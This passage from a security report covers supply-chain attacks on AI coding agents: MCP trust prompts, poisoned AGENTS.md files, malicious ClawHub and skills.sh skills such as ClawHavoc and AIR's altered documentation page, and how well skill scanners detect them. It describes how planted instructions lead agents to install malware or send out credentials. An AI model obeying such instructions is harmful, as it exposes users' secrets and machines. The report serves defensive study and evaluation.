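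A settings file needs protection while the agent works, even if it is in the right place. Adversa later described the SymJack attack, in which a disguised file copy writes the same kind of settings after the user has answered the trust prompt.

### What users learn from the prompt

The programmer who pressed Enter did see a prompt, so the information in it matters. Adversa AI compared the prompts of four command-line agents. All four agents made acceptance the default and could start a project's servers as soon as the user accepted.

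| Agent | Does the prompt mention MCP servers? | Does it list them? | Default answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Yes, I trust this folder |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Yes |

Claude Code's prompt was more informative before version 2.1. It included a warning that `.mcp.json` could execute code, and users could trust everything, trust the folder with MCP switched off, or refuse. The newer prompt reads, "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and includes a notice that Claude Code will be able to read, edit and execute files "here". However, an MCP server can reach any file that the user can, including files outside the project.

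Anthropic had responded to the report about hooks by improving the warning, but its later redesign of the dialog removed at least the part about servers. Users now get less information than in late 2025, although the server launches at a better time.

Anthropic reviewed Adversa's report and declined to treat the behaviour as a vulnerability. It holds that a user who accepts the trust dialog consents to the project's entire configuration, including `.mcp.json` and the settings file. CVE-2025-59536 was a flaw because code ran before the dialog, whereas in TrustFall it runs afterwards, as Anthropic intended. Adversa accepts that Anthropic can set the boundary at the dialog, but argues that users can't give informed consent to something the dialog doesn't mention. When Adversa pointed to the red warning for the other setting, Anthropic replied that the two settings affect different parts of the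 system and that the red warning is an additional layer of defence.

Anthropic's position is reasonable when the user already intends to run the project, since the project's ordinary build scripts could do just as much damage. It is much less convincing when someone downloads a stranger's project to have an agent explain it, because that person may be willing to let the agent read the code but not want to run any of it. The old dialog had an option close to this, and the new one doesn't. Adversa's complaint about the wording therefore seems right even if one accepts Anthropic's boundary.

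Only Anthropic's reply is on record. Adversa tested the other three agents afterwards and decided not to report the behaviour to each company, because it considered it a shared convention rather than a flaw in one product. Its report lists no fix from Anthropic for the TrustFall attack.

A good prompt should show what the user is approving. Gemini CLI comes closest of the four, but a list of names is not enough, because the project's author picks the names and can call a malicious server `linter`. The user also needs to see the command. Even that has limits, as Adversa showed with DeepJack, a later attack on Cursor. Cursor's installation dialog displayed the command, but a long one scrolled out of view. A host could refuse any command too long to display in full, though many users would still struggle to assess a short one.

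Adversa also notes that developers click through generic trust prompts dozens of times a week. It wants a separate prompt for servers, with refusal as the default, so that pressing Enter out of habit doesn't start a server.

Approval prompts don't help when nobody is there to answer them. Many teams use continuous integration, a service that automatically builds and tests every proposed change to a project, and some have added coding agents to review the changes. Claude Code runs there without a terminal, so the trust dialog never appears. Anthropic's official add-on for GitHub also enables a project's servers automatically, so a stranger's proposed change could add a server and start it. In Adversa's test on its own project, the server sent out all the machine's environment variables, including a secret the researchers had planted, seconds after the job began.

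Anthropic's defence of the dialog doesn't apply here, because the user never accepts anything. Adversa advises teams to run the agent only on changes that a person has reviewed, and to block any proposal that edits `.mcp.json` until someone has read it.

### Instruction files that load at startup

A project can also influence an agent without starting a server, because many projects contain a file of standing instructions for coding agents. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (Mohsenimofidi et al., 2025) describes AGENTS.md as an open convention for such files; Codex uses it, while Claude Code looks for CLAUDE.md by default. The files can include build and test commands, naming rules and security advice. The host loads them at startup, so they reach the model before the user's first request.

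Instruction files are harder to check than launch commands. Google Cloud points out that instruction files can affect which tools an agent uses and which files it trusts without containing any exploit code. A legitimate file may well tell the agent to install packages and run scripts, so an instruction to install one more package does not stand out.

On 22 October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported that the company's software had stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing `function-color`, a package already known to be malicious. The agent was following an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder. According to VPNLab's *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026), the 13-kilobyte file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, and near the end it presented the installation as preparation for the user's task.

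Forever Security then showed that a web page can save a file with that name to Downloads without the visitor clicking anything. In its tests, Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90 percent of attempts, and the researchers also reproduced the attack on Claude Code. About half of the company's customers had run a coding agent in Downloads, and Claude Code alone had started more than 1,300 sessions there.

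The web page is a plausible explanation for the original file, but David (2026) notes in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that Forever Security could not determine how the file reached the customer's machine. The usage figures also come from one security company's customers, so they may not reflect how often other people work this way. David advises users never to start an agent in Downloads, which would take almost no effort and prevent this particular attack.

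Forever Security concludes that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the AGENTS.md file in its folder is working as designed. This seems too pessimistic. Forever Security also points out that operating systems block a program downloaded from the internet until the user approves it. A host could do the same with an instruction file that is new or has changed since the user last approved the folder. Mindgard's proposal to bind trust to content would also work if hosts treated instruction files as configuration that needs a new approval. Trust based on a folder's location is especially weak for Downloads, where new files arrive all the time.

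Hosts would also need to run this check more than once. NVIDIA's AI Red Team demonstrated an attack on Codex in which a malicious software package creates an AGENTS.md file during installation. A check of the downloaded project before installation would miss this file because it doesn't exist yet. The attacker can already run code through the package, so the file adds only influence over the code the agent goes on to write.

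Automated review raises a similar problem. *GitInject* (2026) examines agents that review proposed changes in continuous integration, using configurations that thousands of public projects share. If a proposed change adds an instruction file, the agent may load it as trusted project guidance, with more authority than the rest of the change. A stranger who submits a change can then instruct the agent, for example, to overlook a bug or reveal a secret. A host could avoid this by loading instructions only from the version of the project that the maintainers have accepted.

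Some developers have built their own checks. Workloft's *A daily scan for poisoned agent-config files* (2026) describes one for an agent that runs unattended on a schedule and holds real credentials. Workloft was responding partly to a report, which it attributes to the security company JFrog, that 42 projects had been seeded with malicious AGENTS.md files. Its scanner stores a hash of every instruction and hook file, then inspects only new or changed files. It looks for signs such as unusually large files, hidden code, downloads that run immediately, and phrases typical of prompt injection. It can also check a newly downloaded project and signal failure before an agent reads anything.

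The scanner caught all ten malicious files that Workloft wrote to test it. It also flagged three of the 116 real files across Workloft's 43 projects, all of them Workloft's own security hooks. These results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence of how the scanner would handle unfamiliar attacks, since the same developers wrote both the scanner and the test files. Workloft acknowledges that the scanner could miss malicious instructions written in plain English with none of the usual signs. The stored hashes have the same weakness as MCP-Scan's pins, since a file that was malicious on the first day becomes part of the baseline. When the daily scan finds something, it alerts a person and leaves the file where it is.

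## Malicious skills on ClawHub and how well scanners catch them

The shop project's two skills arrived with its code. People also install skills that outside developers publish on registries such as ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry. In early 2026, attackers published hundreds of malicious skills there in a campaign known as ClawHavoc. ClawHub now scans skills, and several research groups have measured how well such scanners work. The best scanners catch nearly all familiar kinds of attack. But most skills are harmless, so even an accurate scanner can raise more false alarms than correct ones.

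### What the ClawHavoc skills did

The SKILL.md file in a ClawHavoc skill told the agent to install another program before it could do its job. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this program stole browser credentials, saved passwords, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) gives a detailed example of the same method, without using the name ClawHavoc. VirusTotal is a Google service that checks files with dozens of antivirus engines. Its example is a skill called "Yahoo Finance", which worked in this order:

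1. The user installed the skill from ClawHub.
2. The SKILL.md file presented a download as a required part of the setup, with separate instructions for Windows and macOS.
3. The user followed the instructions and ran the downloaded program.
4. On a Mac, the program was a version of Atomic Stealer, which collects passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets in the background.

In this account, the user does the setup by hand, whereas Ji and colleagues describe the agent doing it. Both can happen because people and agents read the same file. An agent that already has permission to run commands could finish the setup without asking anyone.

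No antivirus engine flagged the skill itself, which contained almost no code. Sixteen engines recognised the Mac program, but it was on an outside server, not in the package. A registry that only compared uploaded files with known malware would have accepted the skill. VirusTotal caught it by having a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read the whole package and summarise what the skill would do.

### How many skills there were

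Published counts of the malicious skills differ by a factor of almost four. On 2 February 2026, VirusTotal had found 314 from a single ClawHub account, and the number was still growing. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cisco put the campaign at over 800 skills in March, or roughly 20 percent of the registry. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) cites the highest count, a coordinated campaign of 1,184 skills reported by the security company Antiy.

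| Count | Who counted | Date | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 314 | VirusTotal | 2 February 2026 | One account's skills; campaign not named |
| Over 300 | Earlier report cited by Ji and colleagues | 2026 | ClawHavoc |
| Over 800 | Cisco, cited by Ou and colleagues | March 2026 | ClawHavoc |
| 1,184 | Antiy, cited by Guo and colleagues | 2026 | A coordinated campaign; name not given |

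The counts probably rose partly because the attackers kept publishing and partly because later counts included more accounts. If 800 skills were 20 percent of the registry, it held about 4,000. For *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) downloaded all of ClawHub in March and found 48,682 skills, so the 20 percent figure was probably measured when the registry was much smaller. Against the March total, 800 skills would be less than 2 percent.

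### What ClawHub checked before and after

In its February report, VirusTotal advised registries to scan skills at publication. It also offered to help build its scans into OpenClaw's publishing process, so ClawHub was evidently not using them yet. By March, ClawHub combined VirusTotal's scans with its own scanning system, according to *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

ClawHub attaches each scan result to one exact file. For example, a results page on ClawHub (2026) shows that VirusTotal judged version 3.2.0 of a skill called Skill Engineer benign on 30 April 2026, and it gives the package's hash. The verdict can't cover content that changes after the review. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the security company AIR tested this gap with a skill that reportedly reached 26,000 agents.

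Malicious skills kept appearing after ClawHub's scans began. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported several in June, two of which stole data from Macs. In November, *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported a much larger group. These reports can't show whether the scans helped, because nobody has published how many submissions the scans stopped.

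Malicious skills have appeared on other registries too. ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that in November AIR uncovered an attacker who had been publishing fake copies of popular coding skills since July. One of the malicious skills was still listed on the registry skills.sh, with "PASS" marks from three independent security audits.

### Malicious skills and vulnerable ones

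A malicious skill is written to do harm. A vulnerable skill has an honest author but contains a weakness that somebody else could exploit, such as a password written into the code. A registry should remove malicious skills, while vulnerable ones usually need to be fixed.

Surveys find far more vulnerable skills than malicious ones. Guo and colleagues cite research that found at least one security weakness in over 26 percent of skills in major marketplaces. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, by the security company Snyk, examined 3,984 skills and found a critical security issue in 13.4 percent of them, but only 76 confirmed malicious payloads. Wang and colleagues cite Snyk for 1,467 malicious payloads, which is so far above Snyk's own 76 that it probably includes ordinary weaknesses. Unit 42 compared what skills declare with what they do and traced 81.1 percent of its classified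 findings to developers' oversights.

The share of skills that are malicious also varies widely between surveys. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) reports the largest survey, by the security company ESET. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), published in October, reports one of the most recent.

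| Survey | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 150,108 | 400 | 0.3% |
| ESET, reported by Expert Insights | About 900,000 | Over 3,000 | 0.3% |
| Snyk | 3,984 | 76 payloads | 1.9% |
| VirusTotal, October | 35,878 | 6,637 | 18.5% |

VirusTotal's share is much higher because it analysed skills that people had submitted for checking, and people are more likely to submit something they already suspect. The figure from Wang and colleagues is a minimum, since they reviewed by hand only the skills their scanner had flagged. Around 1 percent seems a reasonable working assumption for a large public registry, though the true share could easily be lower.

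### Four ways to scan a skill

Suppose a malicious version of `db-migrate` collects the programmer's cloud password and sends it to a stranger. A scanner could look for this in four ways.

**Pattern rules** search a skill's text for known warning signs, such as a command that downloads and runs a file, or a path where passwords are usually stored. They are fast, and a reviewer can see which rule matched. But they also match harmless skills that use the same commands for good reason.

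**Program analysis** works out what the code does without running it. A common form, taint analysis, marks data from a sensitive source and follows it through the program. If `db-migrate` read the password in one function and sent it out in another, taint analysis could connect the two. It can't detect a theft written only in the English instructions, because there is no code to follow.

**A language model as judge** reads the package and assesses its purpose. It can detect that a database skill has no reason to send a password anywhere, even if the request to do so is in plain English. However, the model has to read the attacker's text, which can mislead it.

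In a **sandbox trial**, an agent uses the skill on an isolated machine while a monitor records which files the skill opens and where it sends data. This shows directly what the skill does, but only for the steps the agent carries out during the test.

Many scanners combine these methods. Cisco's uses pattern rules and taint analysis, then an optional language model review. According to *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete* (Churchill, 2026), NVIDIA's SkillSpector checks a skill against 71 patterns, including signs of prompt injection, data theft and tool poisoning. It then gives a risk score and recommends whether to install the skill. It can also use a language model.

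Wang and colleagues built a scanner called MalSkills to detect attacks spread over several files. In their example, a skill is presented as a tool for fixing remote-access problems. Its SKILL.md instructs the agent to prepare a bundle of diagnostic files, a configuration file adds the user's cloud credentials to the bundle, and a script uploads it to a stranger's server. Each file alone could belong to a legitimate troubleshooting tool. MalSkills first lists the sensitive operations in every file, using ordinary program analysis for code and a language model for prose. It then builds a graph of how data passes between these operations and searches the whole graph for harmful paths, such as the one from the credentials to the server.

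On a test set of 200 real skills, MalSkills had an F1 score of 0.93. F1 combines recall (the share of malicious skills caught) with precision (the share of alarms that are right), and a perfect score is 1. Wang and colleagues then ran MalSkills on 150,108 skills from seven registries. It flagged 620, and they manually confirmed 400 of these as malicious, a precision of about 65 percent. They did not review the skills that MalSkills passed, so the number it missed is unknown.

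### What the scanners miss

A scanner's score depends heavily on the malicious skills in the test. Guo and colleagues collected 703 from public registries and sharing platforms, 81 percent of which came from two accounts. The attack in 86.3 percent was a fake prerequisite like the one in "Yahoo Finance", so a scanner could score very well on this collection by recognising that one method.

They therefore built a broader test, MalSkillBench. A program took attack patterns from known malicious software and from collections of prompt injections, and inserted them into harmless skills. An agent ran each modified skill in a sandbox, and the researchers kept it only if the harmful behaviour occurred. This gave them 3,214 more malicious skills. The 703 real ones and 27 from existing scanner tests brought the total to 3,944, and they added 4,000 harmless skills for comparison.

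Guo and colleagues ran 12 detection tools on the set. The strongest scanner designed for skills caught 98.4 percent of attacks in code but did far worse on attacks written as instructions to the agent. No scanner designed for skills had an F1 score above 0.886. VirusTotal ranked near the bottom on the full set but at the top on the real skills alone, where its recall was 66 percentage points higher. Its high score there mostly reflects one campaign.

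The tests also included tools made for related jobs, such as scanners for ordinary software packages and filters for prompt injection. The tools that caught many attacks did so by flagging almost everything. One of them flagged 3,979 of the 4,000 harmless skills.

Weakness against written instructions matters because attackers often use them. In VirusTotal's October analysis, 62 percent of the 6,637 malicious skills contained no malicious code and instead carried the attack in plain language in their documentation. Only 90 skills, or 1.4 percent, hid the instruction from a person reading the page. These figures rest on VirusTotal's own classification, so they exclude anything its system failed to recognise. Still, they suggest that real attacks have become more varied than the ones Guo and colleagues collected.

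In *SkillsMetric*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured more closely where analysis fails when it doesn't run the skill. Their scanner adds up scores from five checks: suspicious patterns, unusual statistics in the text, taint analysis, odd combinations of code libraries, and mismatches between a skill's description and its code. They tested it on 2,000 harmless skills and 266 malicious ones, which they made mostly by inserting attacks into real skills.

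The scanner caught 62 percent of the attacks overall. It caught 93 percent of data theft attacks, because these usually have to read sensitive data and send it out, and taint analysis can connect the two steps. It caught 42 percent of prompt injections, and the ones it caught contained code. It caught none of the 11 skills that damaged the user's files. These used standard commands for deleting files or changing permissions, which legitimate clean-up scripts also use. The scanner could recognise the commands but could not tell whether the user would want those files deleted. Some of these groups are small, so the percentages could shift in a larger test.

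A language model makes different mistakes from the scanner. When Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 run skills with attacks in their code, it identified 69.3 percent as threats, about the same as the scanner's 67.5 percent on similar attacks. It detected 84.2 percent of the skills that ran a suspicious program file, twice the scanner's rate. But it detected only 55.6 percent of those with hidden data, compared with the scanner's 92.9 percent. Using both should catch more than either alone.

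A small model that runs locally can sometimes replace a large commercial one for reviewing skills, which helps companies that can't send private code to an outside service. Ou and colleagues designed SkillLite for such small models. Ordinary analysis programs first gather evidence from the files. The model infers from SKILL.md what the skill should need to do, then judges the evidence against that purpose. SkillLite's F1 score was 0.905 on MalSkillBench, at 27 seconds per skill, but it fell to 0.807 on another set of real malicious skills whose behaviour researchers had confirmed.

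The attackers in all these results weren't trying to defeat a particular scanner. Ji and colleagues found that disguised versions of malicious skills get past most scanners that check skills without running them.

### Testing a skill by running it

Ji and colleagues responded with SkillDetonate, which judges a skill by its effects. However an attacker writes the skill, stealing a password still involves reading it and sending it somewhere. SkillDetonate has an agent use the skill in a sandbox and watches for such effects at the operating-system level.

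Suppose it tests the malicious `db-migrate`:

1. The agent loads the skill and starts to follow its instructions.
2. The skill asks for the file with the cloud password. The sandbox returns a unique marker instead of a real password.
3. The monitor follows the marker through the agent's text, and through every file and program that handles it, even if a program encodes it along the way.
4. The skill tries to send the data to an address that isn't on the list of trusted destinations.
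5. SkillDetonate reports the skill as malicious.

Under a second rule, the skill may write only to approved folders and may not install or run a program from an untrusted source. This rule would apply to the fake prerequisites in ClawHavoc. If a skill creates new instruction files during the test, SkillDetonate gives them to the agent too, so that it tests instructions that weren't in the original package.

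The markers mainly prevent false alarms. Many legitimate skills read a sensitive file or use the network, and without the markers SkillDetonate could not distinguish them from skills that send the sensitive file out. Switching off the marker analysis barely changed detection but raised the false alarm rate from 2 to 16 percent.

Ji and colleagues tested SkillDetonate on 150 malicious skills from an existing benchmark, each in its original form and two disguised ones. It caught 97 percent and falsely flagged three of 150 harmless skills, or 2 percent. They then tested it on the 622 real malicious skills from MalSkillBench that could run properly in their sandbox, and it caught 87 percent.

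The comparison below includes Cisco's scanner and an agent that the researchers simply asked whether each skill was malicious. The detection rates are for skills in their original form, and the false alarm figures are averages over original and disguised skills.

| | Cisco's scanner | Agent asked for a verdict | SkillDetonate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark attacks caught | 64.0% | 55.3% | 98.0% |
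| Real malicious skills caught | 98.6% | 84.1% | 87.6% |
| Harmless skills flagged | 11.3% | 14.0% | 2.0% |
| Time per skill | 21 seconds | 38 seconds | 153 seconds |

Cisco's scanner did better than SkillDetonate on real, undisguised malicious skills. Most of these skills use the same fake prerequisite, which is easy to detect with a pattern rule. A registry would do well to keep its pattern rules for familiar attacks and add trial runs for other attacks.

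Most of SkillDetonate's misses on real skills happened because the agent read the malicious instruction but did not follow it, so the attack never started and the monitor had nothing to record. A cautious model therefore makes a worse test subject, because a skill that fails to trick it could still trick a user's agent that runs on a weaker model. Ji and colleagues suggest building a test agent that follows every instruction, but they have not yet done so. Other misses happened because the attacker's server had gone offline or the test ran out of time. A skill might also detect the sandbox and delay its attack until the test is over.

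The time per skill looks manageable for a check that runs once. Guo and colleagues cite daily submissions on major platforms rising to over 500. At 153 seconds each, a single sandbox would take about 21 hours to check 500 skills, and a registry could run several at once.

### Why two alarms in three could be wrong

The share of a scanner's alarms that are correct depends on the base rate, which is the proportion of skills that are malicious. Even with a detection rate of 97 percent and a false alarm rate of 2 percent, many alarms could be wrong if few skills are malicious.

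If 1 percent of a registry's 10,000 skills were malicious, SkillDetonate would catch 97 of those 100 and wrongly flag 2 percent of the 9,900 harmless ones, or 198. About one in three of its 295 alarms would be correct. At the 87 percent detection rate for real skills, that share would be 31 percent.

In general, if *p* is the share of skills that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

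*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The next table applies this to 10,000 skills, with *d* at 97 percent and *f* at 2 percent.

| Share malicious | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (as in ESET's survey) | 29 | 199 | 13% |
| 1% | 97 | 198 | 33% |
| 5% | 485 | 190 | 72% |
| 18.5% (as in VirusTotal's submissions) | 1,795 | 163 | 92% |

The same scanner would therefore seem very reliable to VirusTotal's analysts but rather unreliable to somebody checking a whole registry. Benchmarks make it look even more reliable, since about half the skills in MalSkillBench are malicious.

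The false-alarm rate is the least certain number in this calculation. It is based on three errors in 150 tests, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 6 percent. If 1 percent of skills are malicious, between 14 and 66 percent of alarms would be correct across that range.

A scanner's false alarm rate may also differ between a benchmark and a registry. MalSkills wrongly flagged 5 percent of the harmless skills in its test set. At that rate, it would have raised about 7,500 false alarms on the 150,108 registry skills, but only 220 of its alarms went unconfirmed. Perhaps the harmless skills in the test set were unusually hard to tell from malicious ones.

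A scanner can be useful even when most of its alarms are false. If registry staff review only the flagged skills, they have to examine 295 instead of 10,000. Deleting every flagged skill automatically would remove 198 harmless ones. Passing the scan would also lower the chance that a skill is malicious, from one in 100 to about one in 750 even at the 87 percent detection rate.

Chen and colleagues recommend checking skills with fast static analysis first, then using a language model on the suspicious ones, and running skills in a sandbox. If a second check also had a 2 percent false-alarm rate and its errors were independent of the first check's, it would cut the 198 false alarms to about four. The errors are unlikely to be independent, though, because almost any scanner would flag some harmless skills as dangerous.

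### False alarms in practice

Security tools are the clearest example of legitimate skills that scanners flag, because these tools have to mention the attacks they look for. Chen and colleagues ran their scanner on the SKILL.md files of 138,133 real skills, and it flagged 1.75 percent. They read the skills with the highest scores and found that most were legitimate tools for jobs such as finding viruses or testing a network's defences.

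Churchill, who works at Workloft, ran into the same problem with SkillSpector in September 2026. He scanned 53 skills using only the static checks, without a language model. Workloft had written six of the skills, and the other 47 came with tools it used every day. The six passed, but SkillSpector flagged 39 of the 53 and recommended against installing 15 of them.

Almost all of those 15 were official plugins from the companies that make the tools. They included skills for creating other skills and for writing commands and hooks. A pattern rule could easily match these, since a guide to writing hooks has to explain how to make commands run automatically. SkillSpector also flagged a safeguard as an attack. Churchill pointed out that the scanner would have removed much of the standard toolkit if Workloft had let it block installations.

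One company's collection can't establish a general false-alarm rate, and a review by a language model might have cleared some of these skills. But 15 warnings about official plugins would give users a reason to ignore later warnings.

Scanners also disagree with one another. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Erichsen and colleagues), a joint project by OpenClaw and NVIDIA, provides a dataset of 67,453 skill versions for studying cases where VirusTotal, static analysis and SkillSpector reach different verdicts. A registry that blocked every skill flagged by at least one scanner would have the false alarms of all three. If it blocked only the skills that all three flagged, it would let through any malicious skill that one of them missed.

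### Flaws in the software that skills depend on

A scanner can also warn about a non-malicious skill because of the outside software it uses. Many skills with scripts rely on code libraries, and researchers regularly find flaws in old versions. In November 2026, Li, Guo and colleagues published a study of such flaws across their March copy of ClawHub. They looked for unintentional flaws, so their results describe vulnerable skills, not malicious ones.

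Among the skills whose library versions the scanner could determine, 49.6 percent relied on at least one version with a known flaw listed in a public database. Only 3,188 of the 48,682 skills had a suitable list of libraries for the scanner to read, so this percentage can't be applied to ClawHub as a whole.

In 78.3 percent of the affected skills, the flaw was already public when the author published the skill, so ClawHub could detect most of these cases at publication by looking up the versions in the same database. Packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry, mostly become vulnerable after publication, when somebody discovers a flaw in a library they use.

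However, few of the flaws were likely to matter. A flaw in a library is dangerous only if the skill uses the faulty part and an attacker can get input to it. Li and colleagues found that input from the agent could reach the faulty function in 3.0 percent of the affected skills. A registry that warned about every outdated library would mostly be reporting flaws that an attacker could not exploit through the agent.

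Mistakes in the skills' own code were rarer but more serious. The researchers reviewed the flagged code by hand and confirmed 315 skills in which text from the agent could run as a command. They tried to exploit 22 of these flaws in a sandbox and succeeded with 21. They advise registries to deal with such flaws before outdated libraries.

Li and colleagues also gave a live agent 200 of the flagged skills, along with outside content that contained hidden commands. The agent ran the attacker's command for 48.5 percent of the skills. In nearly all these cases, the command ran in the agent's own shell, the program that carries out its typed commands, before the skill had started. The attack reached a flaw in the skill only 5.0 percent of the time. Correcting the skills would have prevented few of these attacks, so Li and colleagues recommend that hosts stop passing a skill's inputs through a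 shell.

The researchers found between 6.6 and 22.8 times as many risky installation commands in SKILL.md files as in the skills' installation scripts, depending on how much of each SKILL.md file they counted. Claude Code does not run those scripts automatically, but the model reads SKILL.md whenever it uses the skill. A scanner that examined only the scripts would miss most of the risky commands, including any written like the fake prerequisites in ClawHavoc.

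## The skill that could change after review

A skill's effect on an agent can change after a registry has scanned the skill. In June 2026, the security firm AIR disclosed a test in which it rewrote a web page that a skill directed agents to read, without changing the skill's files. In July, an attacker added malicious instructions to the files of skills that people were already installing. A host can catch the attacker's edit by checking the files again, but that check would miss AIR's change to the web page.

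### AIR's test

AIR's skill, `brand-landingpage`, interviewed users about their brand and then built a web page for their product with Stitch, Google's design tool. The Hacker News (2026) describes the test in these steps:

1. AIR submitted the skill to a collection on GitHub with 156 skills and about 36,000 stars, which users give to projects they like. The collection accepted it after a few days.
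2. AIR advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.
3. The skill directed the agent to setup documentation on a domain that AIR controlled. At first, the link led to the genuine Stitch documentation.
4. Once many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with one that told the agent to download and run a script.
5. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else. AIR counted about 26,000 agents this way.

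In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) examined the skill's text, which instructed the agent to treat the documentation as the "ground truth", install Stitch's software if it was missing, and handle the setup without bothering the user. Hoppe points out that an honest author would write much the same instructions for a new product. Only the address was false, because it belonged to AIR, not Google.

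Other people could check much of this account. Hoppe found the submission, its review and the file on GitHub. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), an audit dated 23 April, rated the skill safe. The listings also show that the skill's reputation came from the collection it belonged to. By November, skills.sh's *brand-landingpage* (2026) displayed 42,300 GitHub stars beside the skill, all given to the whole collection. An earlier skills.sh listing of the same skill, under a personal account, showed two stars.

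The Hacker News notes that nobody has independently confirmed AIR's figure of 26,000 agents, or its claims that some of them ran on corporate accounts and that it could have taken full control of every one. AIR also had a commercial interest, since its report promoted a managed skill marketplace it was launching. Claude Marketplaces showed 20,200 installs of *brand-landingpage* in mid-May, so a total in the tens of thousands is plausible. But one person can install a skill several times, and install counts don't measure how many agents later read the altered page.

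ClawHub's *Brand Frontend* (2026) records that ClawHub's own scanner rated a nearly identical skill "suspicious" on 19 April, although AIR reported that every scanner it tried passed the skill. ClawHub's scanner flagged the risk that the agent might install software from a source that the registry entry didn't declare. It is unclear whether AIR published this copy, which pointed to a different imitation of Google's site, according to Implexa's *brand-landingpage*. The scanner did not detect that the address was false, but it advised users to verify the software's source before installing it. A user who checked carefully would have found the problem.

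### Why a correct verdict was not enough

The safe verdict was correct for the files the scanners inspected, which contained no malicious code. A scanner that followed the link at that stage would also have found genuine documentation. No scanner could have read the page that AIR published later. In Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026), by contrast, the skills that got past several of the same scanners were malicious from the start.

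Gen Agent Trust Hub made one avoidable mistake in its audit by calling AIR's address "the vendor's domain" and describing the installation as standard. A scanner could check whether a domain belongs to the company whose product it names, which would have exposed AIR's imitation. The check would not help if an attacker later broke into the real documentation site, or if an honest author let a domain lapse and somebody else bought it.

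*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) calls the general fault "checked once, trusted forever". Skill packages are one of its examples, because hosts check a package's signature at installation and rely on that result every time the agent uses the skill. It also links skill packages to a failure to separate data from instructions. AIR's test depended on both weaknesses. The agent fetched the page as reference material, then followed its contents as instructions.

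### The cloned skills on skills.sh

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a real attack on skills.sh, a registry run by Vercel. On 2 July 2026, the attacker copied the entire source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published it under a similar name. The copy included Paperclip's own skills, which were listed on skills.sh by 5 July and were still harmless at that point.

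On 11 July, the attacker added a setup guide to several of the skill folders, with instructions for the agent to download a program from the attacker's server and run it. The program searched more than 100 locations for passwords, keys and other credentials, and sent what it found to the attacker. That day, the leading skill was eighth on the registry's trending list, and six of the cloned skills together showed 46,600 installs.

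The main skill files described ordinary tasks, and the agent would open the guide only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. Some skills referred the agent to another skill, which pointed to the guide. A reviewer who read only one SKILL.md file could easily have missed the malicious command.

By 2 August, the cloned skills had more than 1.7 million installs between them. This total includes repeated installs, several skills from the same project, and copies that people installed before 11 July, so it is not a count of victims.

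The same attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python software. Security researchers identified one in under two hours and the other within an hour, but the malicious skills stayed on skills.sh for about three weeks. The comparison covers only one attacker, but it suggests that skill registries were much slower than package registries to catch malicious updates.

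AIR changed a page outside the package, whereas this attacker changed the package itself. The attacker could then also have used AIR's method by replacing the program that the guide downloaded from a server, without editing the skill again.

### A verdict for each version of a skill

A host can respond to a changed package by storing each verdict together with the content it covers. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClawGuard*, proposed this in April as part of a security layer for OpenClaw. Their Skill Inspector works as follows:

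1. Before the agent uses a skill for the first time, a language model reads the skill's content, *s*, and judges it safe or unsafe.
2. If the verdict is unsafe, ClawGuard excludes the skill from the session.
3. If the verdict is safe, ClawGuard adds *s* to a list of approved content, which it keeps for later sessions.
4. When the agent uses the skill again, ClawGuard looks for *s* on the list. If the content has changed, ClawGuard treats it as a new skill and has the model judge it again.

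The host inspects each version of the skill once, however often the agent uses it. The check comes rather late, since the planner has usually read the description and chosen the skill by then.

The list must identify a skill by its content. Zhao and colleagues explain this clearly, but their pseudocode adds the skill's tool identifier to the list. A developer who followed the pseudocode literally and stored only a name would repeat the mistake behind MCPoison, in which Cursor kept trusting a server after its command had changed.

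Like a pin, a stored verdict preserves mistakes. The judge is the same model that runs the agent, and Zhao and colleagues found that most remaining failures on real suspicious skills occurred with weaker models. So a user who moved to a stronger model would still depend on the old model's approvals. Storing the judge's version with each verdict, and judging again when either the skill or the judge changes, would fix this with little extra work.

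The researchers tested ClawGuard on 84 attacks written into skill files. Across five models, ClawGuard raised the average share of attacks that failed from 56.7 to 86.7 percent. The improvement was largest for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 25.0 to 77.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 97.6 to 100 percent. These results are for all of ClawGuard, which also checks every tool call, so they don't show how much the Skill Inspector contributed. Many of the attacks that still worked looked like company policy. One told the agent to skip the review of any website about sustainable energy and give it a high score.

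### The rule applied to both cases

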